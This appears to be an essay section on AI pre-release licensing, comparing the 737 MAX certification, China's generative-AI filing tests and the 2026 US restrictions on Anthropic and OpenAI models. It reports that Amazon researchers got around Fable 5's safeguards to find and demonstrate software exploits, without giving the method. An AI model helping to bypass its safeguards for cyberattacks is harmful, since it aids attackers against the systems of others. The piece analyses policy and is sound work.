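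The form of the approval may have made the problem easier to miss. According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's preliminary findings, the MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate. Reviewers in such cases concentrate on what has changed, which saves work. But Boeing had a commercial reason to present the changes as small, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive new pilot training. An AI developer that wanted to avoid a full review of an updated model would have a similar reason to play down its changes.

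The FAA also hesitated to use its power to ground the aircraft when new evidence suggested it was dangerous. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

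The MAX shows that formal approval can amount to a regulator signing off on the developer's own judgement. It doesn't show that aircraft certification is ineffective. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Pilot training, air traffic control and independent accident investigation all contributed, so nobody can say how much of this record is due to certification.

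An AI agency would be just as tempted to delegate, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. An agency with a budget for 30 people could easily end up reading a company's test results and approving the company's conclusions. The draft SAFE AI Act would reduce this danger by placing government employees inside the companies, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing employees.

### China's assessment of AI services

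China already reviews many AI services before release. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to file a service with the authorities and carry out a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these rules cover most public chatbots and image generators.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of the process, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company usually starts with a simple registration of its algorithm. For a public generative AI service, it then submits a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accounts that officials or their contractors can use to test the model. If they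 are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, but not of those still seeking approval.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. The process works much like licensing, since officials can keep a service offline until it satisfies them. The lawyers also said the procedures kept changing and differed between companies.

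The tests became more predictable in November 2025, when a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China took effect. The standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks and describes how to test for them.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
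|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Companies must update the questions at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model to pass one fixed test. The last test sets a numerical limit on excessive caution, a sensible feature that most Western proposals lack. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard that their own models must meet.

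The Chinese system had cleared 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The system therefore cleared about 50 new services a month in 2026, whereas a frontier regulator in the United States might receive 20 applications a year.

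The regulator keeps up partly by reviewing some products in less depth. A company whose product only calls a model that has already passed review needs only to register with a local office, and companies had registered 955 such products by the end of October. This is practical when many companies build on one model, although an application can add dangers that the original model did not have.

In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time there from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is still a long time for a frontier model.

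Even with approval before release, China still has to police AI products afterwards. By July 2026, an enforcement campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). App stores must also check that a service has completed its filing before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

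The assessment mainly screens for content. The first group of risks in the standard concerns "socialist core values" and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Other groups concern discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and people's personal rights. The standard lists promoting terrorism and endangering national security, which might cover some instructions for making weapons. But it does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or set a test for any of them.

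The pass marks are also better suited to controlling content than to preventing catastrophe. A model can pass even if 100 of its answers to 1,000 questions are unacceptable before any output filter is applied. That standard may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, which officials can delete later, but it would be far too lenient for instructions that could help someone make a pathogen.

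Screening seems to affect what chatbots tell their users. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes research showing that Chinese models were more likely than foreign ones to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. Training data and companies' own caution could explain part of the difference. Even if screening caused all of it, this would be evidence that screening censors effectively, not that it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

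The rules also focus on services for the public, so they would not have prevented incidents during testing and internal use like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Some Chinese officials hesitate to regulate AI too much in case China falls into the second tier of AI powers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) summarises. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the country sees its technology and economy. The assessment did not stop DeepSeek from becoming an internationally competitive developer. So a government can review hundreds of AI services without destroying its industry, at least when the tests are cheap and the pass marks are modest.

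### Stable products, visible harm and tested methods

Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that frontier models are much less stable products than drugs. They are also much less stable than aircraft. Airlines fly the same design for decades, which gives engineers time to learn from small failures. But the 737 MAX shows that even in aviation, approval is weaker when a product changes and the review does not fully cover the change.

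Harm is also easier to measure in the older industries. The FDA's database of device problems contains about 9.7 million reports, and investigators examine every airliner crash. Officials can use this evidence to withdraw a product, and researchers can use it to check whether the officials were right. An AI agency could similarly count cyberattacks and near misses, but years without a biological attack would not show whether the agency had approved models carefully or had been lucky.

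The third difference, the lack of established trial methods, is a weaker objection to pre-approval than it first appears. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. That was ten years before the British streptomycin trial, which many historians regard as the first modern randomised trial. In 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness, which gave companies a strong reason to run better trials. An AI regulator could likewise start with poor tests and push developers to improve them. But drug regulators had decades to learn from mistakes that each injured a limited number of people. An AI regulator may have less time, and its mistakes may do more harm.

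## The US release controls of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government decided who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law requiring approval and officials had published no standard for granting it. By contrast, the FDA, the FAA and China's internet regulator approve products under published rules.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models |
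| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
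| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House announces that it has finished a framework for reviewing models, but does not publish it |

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order provided no such test for biological weapons or loss of control.

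Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then spent another 30 patching their systems, the public would get the model 60 days after officials did.

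The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This assurance was weaker than it seemed, because another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

The Congressional Research Service's July briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but the law firm Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) that companies outside the scheme might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted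 partners.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Within three days of Fable 5's release, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. The researchers had used Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, because of a national security threat that the caller did not describe.

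The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

A government can therefore stop a frontier model within hours, at least when the model runs on its developer's servers. But Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days, which would have cost society $900 million at the earlier illustrative figure of $50 million a day. The shutdown also hurt some of the people the government wanted to protect. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive work, and they lost it for at least two weeks.

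On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. About 100 organisations regained access, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported.

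### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

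Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds that Commerce's order did not match the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered every foreigner, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve, for example, a Canadian accountant.

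It is also doubtful whether using a model on someone else's servers counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Giving a foreigner the model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that calling this a release is a stretch, because Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

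The government will probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet showing that version to a foreigner does not count as a deemed export.

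In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) takes the government's legal position more seriously. He suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's filters were too weak to stop such answers, and Anthropic disputed that they were. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, so its members evidently doubted that existing law covered such access.

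A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. A developer that has just lost its most powerful products can't easily wait for a court ruling, so Anthropic had to negotiate, however weak the government's legal argument was.

### Two accounts of the danger

The administration gave more than one explanation. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, emphasised the weakness Amazon had found. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked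 to concerns about Chinese access* described another worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

All of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A better filter on Fable 5 would do nothing about a foreign group that could already use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the method worked only in narrow circumstances and that other public models could find the same flaws without it. Two weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it had tested, including some much weaker ones, could also produce the single demonstration of an attack. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers, and the harm prevented (H in the earlier formula) was close to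 zero.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and the results it reported covered only the examples in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a far more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The two accounts cannot both be right, and outsiders would need to see the government's own evidence to judge between them.

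Later events also cannot establish whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a case where bypassing the safeguards had led to a harmful result. One would expect this if the weakness was trivial, but also if officials acted before anybody exploited it.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised officials earlier access to important models, and staff and computing power to help test them. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had said it created no requirement for approval.

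Defenders of the government can fairly say that it heard of a possible weakness in a powerful model, got it fixed and let the model return in under three weeks. The FAA, by comparison, let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relates that a senior White House official told Politico export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Some observers also had little sympathy for the company because it had advertised how dangerous its model was.

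A narrower order might have achieved the same repair. Unless officials were mainly worried about foreign access to Mythos, they could have let vetted American organisations keep using it from the start, instead of restoring their access two weeks later. The ban on foreign employees may even have slowed the repair, since Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem.

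### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was taking a stricter approach.

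OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the company opened a preview to around 20 organisations on 26 June. The administration approved customers case by case, using criteria that TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described as unclear. On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

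OpenAI's safety framework would not have required this delay. The company said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had not reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. One reason it gave for a phased release was that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to the government's role becoming "the long-term default", because this kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. Officials had, in effect, applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the process knew what that standard was.

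No law required OpenAI to agree, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. Suppose a two-week delay costs a developer $200 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $2 billion. Agreeing to the delay is then cheaper whenever refusing carries more than a 10% risk of withdrawal. A voluntary scheme can therefore pressure a company into complying even if it specifies no penalties.

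OpenAI might have accepted a short preview even without the threat, because the same source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) points out that people had wondered whether the June controls singled out Anthropic or began a policy for the whole industry. The request to OpenAI showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

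### Licensing without standards, reasons or appeal

Critics on the left and right both described the result as licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

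The think tank is particularly worried about political misuse. It argues that because the process is secret, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

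There were reasons to suspect that the June order was politically motivated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

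Other evidence points the other way. Officials made a similar but gentler demand of OpenAI, which had better relations with the government. They also lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. On 19 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

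The evidence does not establish retaliation. But without a published standard, an official who acted for good reasons cannot easily prove having done so, and a company that complies cannot tell whether a rival would have got better terms. Customers and investors also have to guess when the government might intervene again. The order also conflicted with the administration's programme to sell American AI systems to its allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted.

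Most of these critics want the government to have some power. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. Several bills in Congress would create such a process.

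The June controls are therefore weak evidence against a licensing statute. An agency that had to give reasons and defend them at a hearing might have issued a narrower order, or found that Amazon's report did not justify one. It might also have taken longer to act against a weakness that turned out to be serious.

### A framework that few have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classified the cyber test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. When asked why the framework would stay private, an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

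Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what to look for, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

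The secrecy favours large companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wanted the White House to publish the framework, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. According to Techdirt, the framework excludes open models altogether. If so, it omits the models for which review before release matters most.

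Much less is public about how the government has handled releases since September. OpenAI's Astra went through a voluntary government review, which Altman called productive in September. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. Officials therefore probably saw Mythos 5.1 before its release in September and Mythos 5.2 before November, but it is unclear what changes, if any, they asked Anthropic to make. The companies also committed in September to hiring auditors, which added outside checks but did not clarify how the government reviews a model.

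The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A large developer that had seen the framework could plan a release around it, while a smaller competitor had to guess at its terms.
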